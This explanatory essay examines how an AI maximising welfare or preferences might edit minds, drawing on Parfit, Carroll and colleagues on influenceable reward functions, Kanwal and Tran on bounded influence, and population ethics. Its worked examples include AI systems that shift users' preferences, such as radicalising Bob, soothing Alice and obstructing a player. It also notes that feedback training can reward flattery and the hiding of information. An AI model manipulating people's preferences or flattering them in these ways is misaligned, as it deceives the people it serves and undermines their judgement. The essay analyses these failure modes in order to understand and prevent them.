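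Derek Parfit suggested that what is good for people might be having things such as knowledge while also wanting or enjoying them. We can represent this by multiplying the two scores instead of adding them. Walter's present life then scores 32 and Plan World scores 18. For Ruth, Plan World scores 72 and Plan Mind scores 30. An AI following this rule would leave Walter to his fishing and give Ruth her varied life. The rule also implies that an achievement that brings no joy at all is worth nothing to the person who achieves it.

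But multiplying also gives the AI a new reason to change minds. If it edited Walter to enjoy mathematics as much as fishing, Plan World would score 72 for him too. An objective list can favour editing even without multiplying. An AI could install ten languages in someone's memory or make two lonely people irresistibly fond of each other, for less than a teacher or a dinner party would cost. A list can favour changing the world only if it specifies how people must acquire its goods, for example by counting only knowledge they worked for or friendships that grew out of their own choices.

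Adding autonomy to the list helps, because taking Walter off the pier would then lower his score. But an AI that maximises the total could still accept a loss of 2 in autonomy for a gain of 3 in knowledge. To rule that out, autonomy would have to limit what the AI may do, like the rights Gabriel discusses, rather than count as just one more good.

### A proposal that combines the theories

*Positive Alignment*, a recent paper whose authors include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, tries to avoid choosing a single theory. It argues that alignment work has concentrated on preventing harm, which can produce systems that are safe but not much good for anyone. It wants AI systems to support flourishing as well, which it treats as a set of different goods with trade-offs among them. On this view, pleasure alone isn't enough, and neither is doing whatever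 the user asks.

Laukkonen and colleagues recognise that such a system could become paternalistic, for example if it pushed everyone towards a narrow set of values while describing this as help. They propose letting individuals and communities decide what the system should promote. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which someone authorises the AI to help them act on their own deeper goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets the goals. When Walter reached for his fishing rod, the AI could remind him that he wanted to read more, but only if he had asked for that help.

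This rules out the simplest hedonist AI, which would remove Ruth's boredom because 10 is more than 8, and an AI that made Walter study because of somebody else's list. But it doesn't rank Plan World and Plan Mind. Laukkonen and colleagues don't claim to offer a full solution, and their account of flourishing includes no exchange rate between pleasure and discovery. Giving control to both individuals and communities also doesn't settle what should happen when Ruth wants Plan Mind and her community has forbidden it, or when 100 people each ask for Plan World and the budget covers it for only one.

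One strand of the research they cite could even lead back towards Plan Mind. They report that neuroscientists are beginning to define flourishing as a set of brain states and dynamics involved in making meaning, and not just as pleasure or freedom from distress. Such states might help show that a life is going well. But an AI that treated them as the goal would have the same reason to choose the easiest route as one that maximised pleasure, and it could try to produce them directly. Ruth might then have the brain states of someone with a meaningful life while doing nothing but listening to her song.

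If Ruth asks for Plan Mind and understands what she would lose, consented guidance gives the AI some reason to agree. The AI might first check whether the request fits her deeper goals, such as a long-standing wish to compose. But if the edit fits those goals too, the AI could justify Plan World only by a judgement about her welfare that she doesn't share.

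## What an AI told to satisfy preferences would do

An AI that satisfied people's preferences wouldn't need a list of what makes a life go well. It could ask Ruth whether she prefers Plan World, the varied life, or Plan Mind, which removes her boredom and repeats one song. But Plan Mind would also change what she prefers. The instruction to satisfy Ruth's preferences is therefore incomplete until someone specifies whether it means her current preferences or the ones she would have after the edit.

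### Two readings of one instruction

Suppose Ruth wants her boredom to end but hates the idea of living for one song. The table shows how well each plan satisfies her, out of 10.

| | By her original preferences | By her resulting preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Plan World | 9 | 9 |
| Plan Mind | 2 | 10 |

Plan World scores the same in both columns because, in this example, it changes only her circumstances.

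Let w be the state of the world, p the preferences Ruth ends up with, and p₀ the preferences she has now. S(w, p | q) is how well an outcome satisfies some set of preferences q. The two readings are then

Resulting preferences: choose w and p to maximise S(w, p | p)

Original preferences: choose w and p to maximise S(w, p | p₀)

The AI chooses both w and p on either reading. The readings differ only in whether it judges the outcome by Ruth's original preferences or her resulting ones. The outcome includes p because Ruth may care what kind of person she becomes, which is partly why she now gives Plan Mind a 2. The AI chooses Plan World if it uses her original preferences and Plan Mind if it uses her resulting ones.

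Philosophers have a similar dispute about welfare. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines choosing between a party and an evening at home with *King Lear*. Whichever he chose, he would be glad of it and never regret it. If only his actual preferences counted, each evening would be better than the other, which is a contradiction. So Parfit also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently. If he would be only mildly glad about the party but very glad about the play, the evening with the play is better for him.

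That argument favours the resulting reading, but it assumes the gladness is a response to the evening. Parfit would be very glad because *King Lear* is worth reading, whereas Ruth would be very glad of the song because the AI had set her gladness at 10.

### Making people easy to please

On the resulting reading, the AI doesn't even have to play the song. It could edit Ruth to want nothing except to sit in the chair she is already in. It could make tenants fond of damp instead of repairing their flats. If 10 is the highest possible score, the cheapest way to reach it is to make people want whatever they already have. (The AI could also create new people with easy preferences, which is a matter for population ethics.)

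Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, accepts much of this. He imagines a billionaire who offers you a new city, career and circle of friends, none of which appeals to you. You can never go back, but a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want all of it and stop missing your old life. The new life would satisfy far more of the desires you would then have. Heathwood wouldn't even consider the offer, yet he thinks he would be better off if he took it. He also thinks it may be rational to refuse.

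An AI could take the same position about Ruth. It could believe that Plan Mind would be better for her and still leave her brain alone because she prefers that. But it would then be following her original preferences.

An AI can also raise the total of satisfied desires by giving people more desires. In Parfit's full version of the addictive drug example, the drug brings neither pleasure nor pain. Each morning you have an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can satisfy at once because someone always supplies the drug. The desire would become very painful only if you waited more than an hour. You would rather not be an addict, but that wish is much weaker than the morning desire. If satisfying the morning desire counts for 8 and frustrating the wish not to be an addict counts for −2, the drug adds 6 units a day, or 2,190 a year. An AI that adds up satisfied desires should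 therefore inject everyone.

Parfit thinks this can't be right. He considers ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have, but someone in agony wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire. If the desire didn't count, the agony wouldn't be bad for them, so he rejects the idea. He instead counts only *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is to be free of the drug, so the injections don't help.

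Heathwood doubts that Parfit's example is possible. If you strongly want something, know that you are getting it and still want it while you get it, it is hard to see how you could feel no pleasure. And if the injection is pleasant, harmless and always available, it seems no worse than a morning coffee. This is a good reply to Parfit's criticism of desire theory, but it is less reassuring about an AI. Coffee is only one new pleasure, whereas an AI that maximised satisfied desires would keep adding cravings for as long as it could satisfy them.

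Parfit's solution also depends on the addict's global preference staying the same. Both before and after the first injection, the addict prefers to be free of the drug. Ruth's global preference would change, since after the edit she would be glad, on the whole, to be living for the song. The AI could change the addict's global preference too, by adding something to the injection that removed the regret.

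### The fox and the grapes

People also lower their own expectations. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster made this the model for what he called *adaptive preferences*. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, on his account, people change their preferences unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. If only preferences matter, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes. Elster objects that the fox rejects the grapes only because it can't have them, so its preference can't justify denying it the grapes. By the same reasoning, the AI in Plan Mind can't justify giving Ruth nothing but a song by pointing to a preference that it installed.

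Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum are more concerned about deprivation. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, a paper about young people who had rejected higher education, describes this as a worry about self-denial in unfavourable circumstances. A girl whose family keeps her out of school may come to say she never wanted to go. Sen and Nussbaum therefore ask what people have reason to value, as well as what they do value.

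One of these objections can apply without the other. Elster's concerns how a preference arose, so it would apply even if the grapes really were sour. Sen and Nussbaum's concerns what the person ends up without, so it requires some view of what a decent life contains, which brings back the list that a preference-based AI was supposed to do without.

Not every adapted preference is suspect. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers want to disregard such preferences completely. A fifty-year-old who no longer hopes to become an Olympic gymnast has probably adapted well. Elster distinguishes sour grapes from *character planning*, in which people deliberately reshape their own desires. Ruth's edit looks like character planning if she asks for it after long thought, but more like sour grapes if the AI edits her because songs are easy to provide. Unlike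 in ordinary sour grapes, though, the AI would be both withholding what she wanted and making her stop wanting it.

### Keeping people as they are

The original reading prevents all this, but it can also prevent changes that people would welcome. Heathwood gives the example of someone who has no desire to try an unfamiliar cuisine and sticks to food that barely excites them. They would love the new food if they tried it, but if we judge only by their current desires, the usual meal is still better for them. The problem is more serious for a child, because an AI that judged a whole life by the preferences of a six-year-old would shape the adult's life around what they wanted at six.

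The example assumes that Plan World leaves Ruth's preferences alone, but even this plan would surely change them, since decades of cello lessons would affect what she enjoys. If she now finds modern music ugly, an AI on the original reading would have a reason to keep her away from the teacher who would bring her to love it.

The AI could update its record of Ruth's preferences every morning, but then it would judge whatever state she was in by the preferences she had in that state. Suppose an accident removed her boredom on Monday night. The AI would refuse to undo the change on Tuesday, even though it would have refused to make it on Monday.

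### A model in which preferences change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores every step. They then replace the single reward function with a set of them, one for each "cognitive state" the person could be in. A cognitive state covers anything that affects the person's judgements, including beliefs and moods. The AI's actions can change both the person's cognitive state and the outside world.

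The paper's opening example is Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. It isn't obvious which Alice the assistant should obey. The paper then supposes that training has taught the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, though the Alice who made the first request would have been horrified.

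In another example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob scores each step of being left alone at 10 and each step of conspiracy content at −100. The content turns him into a believer, who scores it at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step. Over two steps, constant conspiracy content totals −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone totals 20. Over three steps, the content totals 100 and leaving him alone totals 30. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore make Bob a conspiracy theorist.

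Ruth's case works the same way. If she scores the first year of Plan Mind at 2 and every later year at 10, n years total 10n − 8, compared with 9n for Plan World, so Plan Mind has the higher total once n exceeds eight. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for simple cases in which the person can change only once and can't change back. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, an AI that adds up moment-by-moment scores and plans far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

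Their most troubling example may be Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her, but once it has got her exercising, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would say the AI should nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a formula that uses only these numbers must treat them the same way. Any reason to treat them differently has to come from something the numbers leave out, such as whether the influence bypasses the person's judgement or whether exercise is good for people.

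### What present training rewards

Carroll and colleagues argue that existing methods already involve a choice between earlier and later preferences, usually without anyone having decided which should count. Recommender systems that learn by reinforcement typically treat each click as a reward. A click reflects what the user wants at that moment, so the system adds up momentary preferences, as in Bob's case, and can get more reward by changing them.

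Other methods first learn what a person wants and then train an AI to pursue it. If the AI never updates what it learned, it keeps pursuing those initial preferences. A therapy chatbot trained this way on a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought might go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

In the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a response after they have read it. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring everything by the preferences a person ends up with. This rewards the model for winning the reader over by any means that works, including flattery and hiding information. Researchers have found flattery and deception in language models.

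Carroll and colleagues set out the simplifying assumptions behind these comparisons. Real feedback comes from many people in different moods, and training combines it in ways that match none of the simplified cases. The researchers think the real mixture is probably worse, because nobody designed it to make a sensible trade-off between a person's earlier and later selves.

### Eight ways to choose the judge

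Carroll and colleagues then compare eight objectives an AI could have when preferences change.

| Objective | Which preferences judge the outcome | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Favours changes that make later moments easy to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person starts with | Locks people in, and can make their later selves miserable |
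| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people's preferences to improve |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those of the moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing it may do |
| Myopic reward | Those of the moment, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable and can still favour influence |
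| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| ParetoUD | All those the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is even worse for Bob than real-time reward. An AI that followed it would show him conspiracy theories even if it had only one step, since the believer he became would score that step at 100. Looking only one step ahead doesn't reliably help either. Clickbait pleases users immediately but loses their trust later, so a short-sighted system serves clickbait that a far-sighted one might avoid.

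Initial reward has a less obvious fault, which Carroll and colleagues illustrate by adapting a case of Parfit's. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI that judges by this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates the life and scores each step of it at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because the old Derek would have wanted it to. An AI that follows initial reward can therefore change people and then ignore what they think of the change.

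Carroll and colleagues proposed ParetoUD, whose name combines "Pareto efficient" with "unambiguously desirable". It allows an action only if every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing. This would protect both Bob and Derek, but it works badly for Ruth. Suppose she rates her present bored life 5, while an edited Ruth would rate that life 6 and Plan World 4, because the lessons would interrupt her song. Plan Mind fails because the present Ruth rates it only 2. Plan World fails too, because the edited Ruth would prefer doing nothing. The AI would therefore have to leave Ruth bored because of preferences she never comes to have.

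Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple solution, even for an AI that knows everyone's preferences and how they would change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to do so. This reason for optimism may not apply to an AI that can edit minds, since friends and teachers can change someone only slowly and by means the person can resist.

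### Limiting how far an AI may change people

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that an AI can't avoid influencing what people want, so the aim should be to govern that influence. They describe preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and values. Interaction with other people and tools continually forms and revises these layers. Kanwal and Tran would let an AI pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five constraints.

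Two of the constraints do little to protect Ruth. *Inner coherence* limits the conflict an AI may cause between the layers. An edit that removed her boredom but left her longing for discovery could violate it, but the AI could fix that by removing the longing too. *Reflective endorsement* limits how dissatisfied the person may be when looking back. Kanwal and Tran measure this by the preferences the person has at the end, so Plan Mind would pass because the edited Ruth would have no regrets.

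*Epistemic integrity* forbids the AI to make people's factual errors worse, which rules out lying to Ruth but not editing her. *Empowerment* asks the AI to preserve people's future options when it is unsure what they want. Kanwal and Tran recognise that these options must include what people may come to want, as well as what they are able to do. If Ruth could leave the song at any time but would never wish to, she would still have the ability to leave but would have lost the possibility of wanting to.

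The main protection is *bounded influence*. At each step the AI compares the preferences it expects a person to have with those they would have had under a baseline, such as no intervention. It must keep each gap below a fixed limit and their sum within a budget. Suppose Plan Mind puts Ruth 8 units from her baseline each year for 300 years, for a total of 2,400. Cello lessons that leave her with a lasting love of music might put her 1 unit away, for a total of 300. A budget of 500 would permit the lessons and block Plan Mind, but a budget of 200 would block both. Because the gaps add up, any lasting change eventually exhausts the budget, even one Ruth is glad of.

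Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance. They say a no-intervention baseline suits preventing manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where leaving preferences alone may itself do harm. They also criticise ParetoUD as likely to recommend inaction too often. Their own framework avoids this by requiring somebody to decide which changes count as improvements, so it makes the disagreement about Ruth more precise but doesn't resolve it.

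### Changing preferences through the world

An AI can do much of this without touching anyone's brain. Carroll and colleagues describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who has to deliver three onions for every finished dish. The player at first enjoys delivering only the dishes, but each onion delivered moves their taste half the remaining distance towards onions, from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. A player who loves onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per dish instead of one. So a robot that maximises the player's enjoyment has a reason to block the way to the plates until the player gives up, carries onions and comes to enjoy delivering them.

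The evidence from real systems is less direct. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the posts people saw shifted the emotions in their own posts very slightly. In another study, people who deactivated their Facebook accounts before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. Both experiments show that a platform can affect its users, but neither tested whether a system had learned to make people easier to satisfy.

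*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this work from single users to whole populations and traces that worry to a 2022 paper by Carroll and others. They showed that recommender systems can gain an incentive to move users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, but their experiments used simulated users. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) draws the economic conclusion that a system can become very good at satisfying wants it helped to create. Its success is then poor evidence that it has done anyone any good.

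### Asking what Ruth wants to want

If the original reading counts people's preferences about their own preferences, it blocks fewer welcome changes. Suppose Ruth wants her evenings to stop feeling tedious but also wants to keep her curiosity. An edit that made boredom painless might then score higher than Plan World by her original preferences, while Plan Mind would still score 2. The AI could also teach her to like modern music if she wishes she understood it.

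This works only if the AI goes by the wishes she had before the edit. If it consulted her afterwards, it could give her both a liking for the song and a wish to have that liking. But such wishes can also change for good reasons. A young man in a monastery might want never to lose his faith, and an AI that held him to that for three hundred years would be enforcing a wish he had long since given up.

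Informed consent is a stricter requirement, because Ruth has to agree to a particular edit before it happens. The preferences it would give her can't affect her answer, since she doesn't have them yet, but the AI can still influence her by how it asks. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the facts are the same. An AI that gained from every edit would have a reason to choose the true description most likely to make her agree. Ruth would be safer if someone with nothing to gain explained the choice to her.

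Even honest information may not be enough. Carroll and colleagues discuss the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who doubted that people can choose rationally when a decision will change the standards they choose by. Richard Pettigrew replies that they can take a weighted average of what their different selves would want. In the example above, Ruth now rates World 9 and Mind 2, while the edited Ruth would rate them 4 and 10. If the edited Ruth's ratings have weight k and the current Ruth's have weight 1 − k, World averages 9 − 5k and Mind averages 2 + 8k, so Mind wins when k is above about 0.54. But Ruth would have to choose k, and the edited Ruth would presumably choose a higher value.

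Consent is probably still the best protection against an AI that would edit people for its own convenience. It is much weaker protection against mistakes such as turning Derek into a poet, because he would have agreed to the change.

### Trying the edit and undoing it

Ruth could learn more by trying Plan Mind for a year. But if the edited Ruth can extend the trial, she will, since she rates her new life 10, and the edit would become permanent in practice even though it could be reversed. So the AI would have to restore her boredom automatically, on a date she had agreed to in advance, even if she begged it not to. This is a harsher form of Alice's problem, because the AI would be ending a happiness that Ruth still wanted.

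The restored Ruth could then compare the two lives, which neither of the others could do, but her verdict has weaknesses too. If the edit changed how she forms memories, she may not remember accurately what the year was like. She might also ask for the song back because the trial had left her wanting it without especially liking it. A year is also too short to show what a century of the song would do to her friendships.

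Still, a trial provides Ruth's verdicts from before, during and after the edit. If she was willing beforehand, happy during the year and still in favour a few months after it ended, the AI would have fairly good evidence that she wants the edit. Requiring all three verdicts to agree is stricter than ordinary consent but much less restrictive than ParetoUD, because it gives no veto to a Ruth who never exists. If the verdicts conflict, the trial can't settle which Ruth the AI should believe.

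### What Ruth would want if she knew more

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should pursue humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. The AI would act on the wishes people would share under these conditions. Yudkowsky was writing about humanity, but Carroll and colleagues note that the idea also applies to one person. An AI serving Ruth would try to work out what a wiser Ruth would want it to do for her.

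Using a hypothetical Ruth as the judge seems to remove the problem, because the edit never touches her. However, the AI would have to start from Ruth as she was before any edit, since a wiser version of someone who loves only one song may still love only that song. The process would also have to avoid recreating the problem within the hypothetical. A better-informed Ruth should know what it is like to live under Plan Mind. If she learns this by undergoing the edit in her imagination, the judge has changed after all, but if she doesn't learn it, she lacks the most relevant piece of information. The AI could let her undergo the edit, restore her and then ask her, but that would be a reversible trial, with the same uncertainty about which version of her to believe.

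Carroll and colleagues class the proposal as a privileged reward, in which one set of preferences counts as correct. They object that nobody can reach the ideal state of mind it describes, so nobody can report what they would want in it. If the AI said that a wiser Ruth would want the song, Ruth would have to trust it, because she couldn't tell a correct prediction from a convenient one. She could reasonably insist that the AI also get her consent, so that a mistaken prediction wouldn't be enough for it to alter her mind.

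Some people might object even to a perfect extrapolation of preferences. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher, considered defining a person's good as what they would now desire if they foresaw and vividly imagined all the consequences of their choices. Parfit says Sidgwick rejected this definition because some people's desires might still be irrational. Rawls's mathematician, for example, might know all the facts and still prefer to count blades of grass. If a fully informed Ruth wanted the song and had consented to the edit, an AI told to satisfy preferences would have no reason left to refuse her.

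## Population ethics and the world of identical happy lives

Ruth can refuse an edit because she already exists, but someone the AI has yet to create can't refuse anything and will probably be glad of whatever tastes the AI gives them. Requiring consent therefore does little to limit an AI that designs new people. Such an AI needs some view of which population would be best, and several such views favour making everyone alike.

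### One ideal genome and one ideal childhood

*Utopic Nightmares* describes how a series of kind decisions could lead to a world of identical people. An advanced civilisation could detect tiny genetic disadvantages, so it would seem unfair to give any child less than the ideal genome. It would seem just as unfair to raise some children less well than others, so every child would get the same ideal care. Jozdien assumes that genes and upbringing together determine personality, interests and skills, so these children would all turn out the same.

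The weak premise is that only one combination of genes and upbringing is best. When a commenter asks why no variation could be harmless, Jozdien replies that two different designs are unlikely to score exactly the same on happiness, intelligence and virtue. But Jozdien concedes that if there were more than one optimum, there would probably be many, and people might then not be identical. The same genes and care also wouldn't be enough to make people identical, since identical twins who grow up together still differ. The AI would also have to give every child the same experiences.

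What is best for one person can also depend on who else exists. For example, four people who would each be happiest as drummers would not make a good band together. Another commenter similarly argues that people seem to enjoy friends who aren't clones of themselves, so a mixed population might be happier than a population of any single type. Jozdien answers that the AI could produce that extra happiness directly. A hedonist can accept this, but someone who thinks friendship is good in itself has no reason to accept the feeling as a substitute for friendship.

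Uniform populations are also fragile, because a disease or design flaw that harms one person can harm them all. Jozdien would leave such threats to an artificial general intelligence. That might work for diseases, but it is less reassuring for a flaw in the template if the same AI chose it.

### A budget of 1,000 units

An AI might also make everyone alike to get as much welfare as possible from limited resources. Suppose it has 1,000 units of resources for creating new people. It can create people like Ruth, who need teachers, travel and new problems, or people who never get bored and need very little.

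| | Varied lives | Lives without boredom |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each life | 10 | 1 |
| Welfare of each life | 9 | 8 |
| Number of people | 100 | 1,000 |
| Total welfare | 900 | 8,000 |
| Average welfare | 9 | 8 |

Greaves, in *Population axiology*, expresses the total view as the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. On this view the lives without boredom are far better, by 8,000 to 900. The *average view* ignores the number of people and prefers the varied lives, by 9 to 8. *Critical-level* views subtract a fixed threshold c from each person's welfare before adding up, so that only welfare above the threshold counts in favour of creating someone. The two populations are then equally good when

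100 × (9 − c) = 1,000 × (8 − c)

which gives a c of about 7.9. Below that the critical-level view agrees with the total view, and above it the varied lives win.

An AI that followed the total view would spend the whole budget on identical lives, because each unit spent on them produces 8 units of welfare, while each unit spent on varied lives produces 0.9. If the AI later found a design that produced 8.1, it would switch everything to that. This search would end with *hedonium*, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure per unit of resources as possible. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026) proves that most standard population theories favour uniformity, and it mentions the phrase "tiling the universe with hedonium" for such a future.

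One comment on *Utopic Nightmares* suggests how the total view could avoid favouring the identical lives. On some theories that treat minds as computations, two copies of the same mind count morally as one. If the 1,000 people without boredom were exact copies, their total would then be 8 instead of 8,000, far below the total for the varied lives. But the AI could give each copy a different favourite song. Unless the theory specifies how different two minds must be to count separately, this small change would restore most of the 8,000.

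The average view avoids this result but has other serious faults. It ranks a single person with a welfare of 9.1 above a hundred people with 9. It can also rank adding miserable people above adding happy ones, which philosophers call the *Sadistic Conclusion*. Suppose a hundred people with a welfare of 9 already exist. Adding a thousand people at 8 lowers the average to about 8.1. Adding five people at −5, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it only to about 8.3, so by this measure it is better to add the five miserable people.

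Critical-level views face the same problem. With a threshold of 7.9, adding a thousand people with a welfare of 7 lowers the value of the world by 900, while adding the five miserable people lowers it by only 64.5. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) thinks "sadistic" is an unfair label, since people who hold such views would still regret the misery, but he can't see how the views could be true. Greaves notes that a higher threshold makes this problem worse. A more modest threshold of 2 avoids the most absurd cases, but then the lives without boredom come out ahead by 6,000 to 700. Critical levels were never likely to exclude the people without boredom, because their lives are nearly as good as the varied ones.

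Greaves also describes compromise theories, on which extra people matter less as the population grows. One version multiplies average welfare by a factor that rises with the number of people, n, up to a limit. If that factor is n / (n + 100), the lives without boredom score 7.3 and the varied lives score 4.5. If it is n / (n + 10), the lives without boredom score 7.9 and the varied lives score 8.2. So the AI's decision would depend on the constant added to n, which nobody knows how to choose.

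### A hundred people who already exist

The choice looks different if the 1,000 units already support a hundred people with varied lives. The AI could edit them so that they never get bored, and use the 900 units this frees to create 900 more people like them. Total welfare would again rise from 900 to 8,000.

Many people would object that this makes the hundred worse off for the sake of people who don't exist. Philosophers who hold *person-affecting* views take that objection seriously. Jan Narveson summed up the idea in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On such a view, the edit lowers the welfare of each of the hundred people by 1 unit and adding 900 new people doesn't count in its favour, so the AI should leave the hundred as they are.

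A person-affecting view can support editing minds. If the hundred people were bored and had a welfare of only 6, editing their minds to raise it to 8 would be an improvement. But giving them varied lives would raise it to 9, and the AI has enough resources to do that for everyone. On this view, the AI loses nothing by spending all 1,000 units, because the people it could otherwise have created have no claim on those resources. The argument that editing saves resources is therefore much weaker on this view.

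Neutrality about new people, the view that adding them makes the world neither better nor worse, is hard to state consistently. Suppose the AI could create Anna with a welfare of 9 or of 8. If creating her at either level leaves the world exactly as good as it was, then the two worlds with Anna are equally good, even though she is better off in one of them. A defender can avoid this contradiction by saying that a world with Anna is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as one without her. But that gives the AI little guidance about whether to create a hundred varied lives in an empty galaxy, a thousand contented ones, or none.

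Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a strict person-affecting view also implies that we have no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, which few people accept. Some versions do oppose creating lives that are worse than nothing, and milder ones give existing people extra weight but still count everyone else. In the example, editing the hundred lowers their total welfare by 100 units and gives the newcomers 7,200. The hundred's welfare would have to count more than 72 times as much as the newcomers' for the AI to decide against editing them.

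### Muzak and potatoes

The best-known objection to the total view concerns lives much worse than those in the budget example. In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986), Parfit imagines an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. These people never suffer, but the only good things they have are muzak (bland background music) and potatoes. Parfit compares their world, which he calls Z, to a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop of milk but together may hold more than a few full bottles.

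Ten billion people with a welfare of 9 each have a total welfare of 90 billion. If a life of muzak and potatoes has a welfare of 0.1, more than 900 billion such lives would have a larger total. The total view therefore implies what Parfit named the *Repugnant Conclusion*: for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population with lives barely worth living would be better.

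Parfit thought nobody could produce Z in practice. A person needs food, shelter and much else before life is worth living, and the resources that get them to that point add nothing to total welfare. Suppose each person needs 9 units to reach that point. A budget of 1,000 units could then support only about 110 people at a welfare of 0.1, for a total of 11, far less than the 900 from varied lives. Parfit still thought Z was a fair test of the total view because it was "merely technically impossible".

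Contentment that takes few resources could make it possible. If the AI could build a mind that needed 0.001 units and had a welfare of 0.1, the same budget would support a million of them. Their total welfare would be 100,000, more than ten times the total from the lives without boredom. An AI that followed the total view would face this choice in practice.

Removing boredom would help to make such minds possible. In his 2016 paper, Parfit corrected his earlier description of Z, in which people had only muzak and potatoes. Some of these people would compose long poems in their heads and live fairly well, he now thought, while others would find their lives worse than nothing. To keep everyone's life just barely good, he instead imagined beings psychologically much simpler than us, which could include creatures that never tired of muzak.

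In the earlier essay, Parfit also applies the question to a single life, choosing between a *Century of Ecstasy* and a *Drab Eternity* of muzak and potatoes. Each drab day has some small value, so if values add up, the eternity must eventually be worth more than the century. Parfit prefers the century and denies that any number of drab days could be as good. An AI offering Ruth endless repetitions of a mildly pleasant song would have to answer this objection, even if it never created anyone.

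Rejecting the total view isn't enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, however. Suppose a hundred people have a welfare of 9, and the AI uses spare resources to create 900 contented people at 5. The newcomers have good lives and harm nobody, so adding them doesn't seem to make the world worse. The AI then redistributes resources so that all 1,000 people have a welfare of 6. Total welfare rises from 5,400 to 6,000 and everyone is now equal, which seems better. So a thousand people at 6 can't be worse than a hundred at 9. Parfit calls this the *Mere Addition Paradox*, because most people also believe that the larger, less happy population is worse. He gives a similar but longer argument that leads to lives of muzak and potatoes.

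Parfit replies in that essay that losing the best things in life can outweigh a gain in total welfare. At some point a redistribution would mean losing Mozart's music, and he thinks we could reject that step even if the people who would gain are worse off than those who would lose. But good things range fairly smoothly from Mozart through Haydn to muzak, so any stopping point looks arbitrary. Parfit admits that the view sometimes seems crazy to him.

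In 2016 Parfit tried to explain why there need not be a sharp stopping point. Comparisons between very different goods are often imprecise. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the first writer's life is clearly worse than the second's. Similarly, a long series of changes might lead to a much worse world even though no single step makes the world worse. Parfit grants that it is implausible to deny that one of the small steps is an improvement, but he thinks it is more implausible to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. If he is right, an AI would have to compare each new population with the original one as well as with the previous one.

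None of this is a direct objection to the population of 1,000 people without boredom, because their welfare is 8, far above the level of a life barely worth living. Someone who still finds that population much worse than the varied one must object either to what the lives lack or to how alike they are.

### Minds that get more from less

Shulman and Bostrom argue that future digital minds could get far more welfare than humans can from the same resources. They call a being that does this to a superhuman degree a *super-beneficiary*. The people without boredom are super-beneficiaries on a small scale, since they get 8 units of welfare from one unit of resources, while Ruth's kind get 0.9.

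Digital minds could need fewer resources than humans to stay alive. Shulman and Bostrom consider a case in which the energy that sustains a human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Faster hardware could also let a mind live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. The extra time would benefit minds that already exist, so a person-affecting view can count it as a gain.

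A designer could also remove limits on human pleasure, such as boredom, tolerance and the need to be hungry before enjoying food. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that natural selection favored intense pain more strongly than intense pleasure, because an animal can lose its whole future by staying in a fire for a few moments, while no single meal gains it nearly as much. Designed minds might therefore have pleasures as strong as the worst human pains. This part of the argument is speculative, since nobody knows whether a digital mind could feel anything.

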